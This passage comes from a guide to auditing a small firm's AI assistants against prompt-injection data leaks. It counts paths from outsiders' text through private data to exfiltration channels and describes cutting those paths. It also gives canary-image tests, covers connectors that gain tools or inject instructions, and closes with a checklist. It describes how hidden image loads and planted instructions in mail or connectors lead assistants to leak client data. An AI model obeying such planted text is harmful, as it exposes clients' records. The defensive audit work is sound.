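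A draft that contains an externally hosted image can also leak data when someone opens it, as Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user did. The office manager has the assistant put a canary image in a draft, then opens the draft on each computer and phone the firm uses for mail. Opening it on one phone sets off an alert, so the payroll clerk changes that phone's image setting and the office manager repeats the check.

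The partner then disconnects the Drive from the personal account. Client files reached that account only through the Drive, so this removes both a private data source and an untrusted input. Three paths remain, each running from web pages through memory to one of the three channels. The memory still holds clients' names, and old chats may hold more. When Claude retrieves data through a connector, for example, Anthropic keeps that data with the chat until the user deletes the chat. The partner deletes the chats and the memory, then closes the account so that the memory can't fill up again.

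| Stage | Office assistant | Personal account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 | 92 |
| Office assistant restricted, web research moved | 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Drive disconnected from the personal account | 12 | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 | 15 |
| Memory deleted | 12 | 0 × 1 × 3 = 0 | 12 |

### What the firm gave up

The staff notice the loss of web access most. They used to ask the office assistant to compare a client's figures with the current tax thresholds. Now they look up the thresholds in the research account and type them into the office assistant, which takes a few minutes each time, and they might copy a number wrongly.

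The office manager has to send invitations by hand again. The assistant still writes reminders to clients who are late with their receipts, but it no longer sends them, so somebody has to open and send each one. The partner lost nothing useful by giving up the personal account, but the firm raised the office assistant's usage limit so that nobody would go looking for another free tool at the next deadline.

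A firm that used ChatGPT would make similar sacrifices if it turned on Lockdown Mode. Bookkeepers in particular might miss the Finances feature, which OpenAI disables in that mode on personal accounts and on Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

### Why it accepts the remaining paths

All 12 remaining paths end in a draft that a person sends. They combine four private data sources with inbound mail, invitations and client files. The worst path still scores 331, which keeps it near the top of any ranked list. The firm therefore needs a reason to leave it open.

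The firm could reach zero by blocking drafts too, but drafting replies to clients is the main reason it pays for the assistant. It would lose that benefit to prevent a leak that happens only if the assistant follows instructions in an outsider's text and puts another person's data into a draft, and the sender fails to notice.

The sender's attention is the weak point. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command, and a busy payroll clerk might send a bad draft just as easily. The firm has some reason to expect better, since its staff know the clients, send only about a dozen drafts a day and have to open each one before it can be sent. But the firm hasn't measured how many bad drafts its staff would catch.

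It therefore adds two rules. For a new message, the sender replaces the address the assistant chose with the right one from the firm's address book. This doesn't help with a reply to the attacker's own email, because the sender expects that address. So before sending any reply, the sender checks that it doesn't mention any other client or include an attachment the sender didn't choose.

The firm also moves its password resets to a mailbox that no assistant reads. The most sensitive thing a draft could then reveal from the main mailbox is a client's correspondence, which is level 2. Payroll files in the Drive are still level 3. If the firm also held medical letters, it would be sensible to give up drafting in any session that can read them.

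### What the count leaves out

Moving the password resets made the firm safer, but the count stayed at 12 because the mailbox was still one source. It would also have stayed at 12 if the assistant had become able to open attachments, since inbound mail was already on the list.

The count depends on which inputs the office manager thought of. The firm didn't list links that open the assistant. SearchLeak, the Copilot flaw that needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link, began with that kind of input. Adding it would raise the remaining 12 paths to 16. The firm also counted memory only as a source of private data, but memory can hold an outsider's text. Counting it as an input too would raise the total to 4 × 5 × 1 = 20. The office manager reads through the office memory, deletes two notes that came from web pages and adds a monthly check to the calendar.

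Leaks that don't depend on an outsider's text are also missing. Someone at the firm could still paste a client's records into a free chatbot or send a correct draft to the wrong client. *How to Get Breached, Step 5* (Carr, 2026) calls using the free chatbot this way a tempting shortcut and a fast way to lose control of clients' most sensitive records. The firm handles these risks with its one-page rule on which product to use for which data.

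The biggest gap is that the count describes one day. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026, and 931 of them, or 37%, changed in some way. If the firm's three connectors were typical and changed independently, the chance that at least one changed in those six weeks would be:

`1 − (1 − 0.37)³ = 75%`

Many of the changes were minor, such as a reworded description, and PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors. But 21 read-only connectors gained tools to create, edit or delete things. A Google Drive connector went from 35 tools to 47, and the new ones could share, upload, overwrite and delete files. If the firm's Drive connector gained a sharing tool and nobody blocked it, the office assistant would have a second channel and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 paths, twice as many as before.

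Connectors can also add their own instructions to what the model reads, and 283 of them began doing so in the same period. One of these instructions was to send feedback to the connector's maker whenever a tool gave poor results. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could contain sensitive information the user was working on. The instruction came from the maker, which is outside the firm, and no attacker was involved.

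A restriction that exists only because a product lacks a feature is especially likely to disappear. For example, 9to5Google reported that Claude's Gmail connector could not send mail until Anthropic added the feature. Every month, the office manager therefore compares each connector's list of tools with a saved screenshot.

### A shorter audit for one person

Someone who works alone can do most of this in an afternoon, because they have no colleagues to interview and no shared folders to trace across several people's assistants. One sheet can hold all the lists. The search for forgotten accounts still matters, because people easily forget tools they have tried, as the partner did.

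Suppose a freelance translator uses one assistant that can read a mailbox and has a memory. Outsiders' text can arrive through mail and web pages, and data can leave through sent mail, web fetches, search queries and images. Two sources of private data, two ways in and four ways out make 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 candidate paths. The translator could do web research in a separate session with no memory, turn off web access and outside images in the mail session, and send every draft by hand. That would leave 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 paths.

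With so few paths, the translator can skip the scores and write each path as a sentence, such as "A stranger's email makes the assistant put a client's unpublished text into a reply that I send." The sentences usually make it clear which path would do the most harm.

The translator can also assume that the assistant sometimes follows planted instructions, and skip testing for that. It is still worth testing whether the assistant will load a picture from a canary address and whether it will email a second address. The translator should repeat both tests after the settings change.

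The translator has no second person to notice a mistake. Waiting a day before checking the finished list helps a little. So does asking a friend to read the questions below aloud and accept only answers the translator can show on the screen. A sole trader also needs a printed page with the steps for disconnecting the assistant, because nobody else will know them.

### The one-page checklist

Answer the questions for every assistant on the list. If an answer is "no" or "I don't know", deal with that question before going on.

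| | Step | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventory | Have you listed every assistant that anyone uses for work, including personal accounts and features inside other software? |
| 2 | Inventory | Have you checked the lists of linked apps in your mail, file and calendar accounts? |
| 3 | Inventory | Do you know everything each assistant can read, including its memory, old chats and saved files? |
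| 4 | Inventory | Have you marked the data that would do serious harm if an outsider saw it? |
| 5 | Ways in | Do you know who can write or change each thing the assistant reads? |
| 6 | Ways in | Does your list of outsiders' text include attachments, invitations, client files and web pages? |
| 7 | Ways out | Have you checked whether the assistant can open web pages, run searches or load outside images? |
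| 8 | Ways out | Do you know what it can send, share or publish without a person's approval? |
| 9 | Tracing | Can you say, for each path, who writes the text, what the assistant reads and who receives it? |
| 10 | Tracing | Have you put the paths that would do the most harm at the top? |
| 11 | Testing | Have you tested the ways out on your worst paths, using only invented data? |
| 12 | Cutting | Do you do web research in a session that has no private data? |
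| 13 | Cutting | Have you blocked every way of sending data that you don't need? |
| 14 | Cutting | Did you repeat the same test after each change and write down the result? |
| 15 | Repeating | Have you set a date for the next check and named the person who will do it? |
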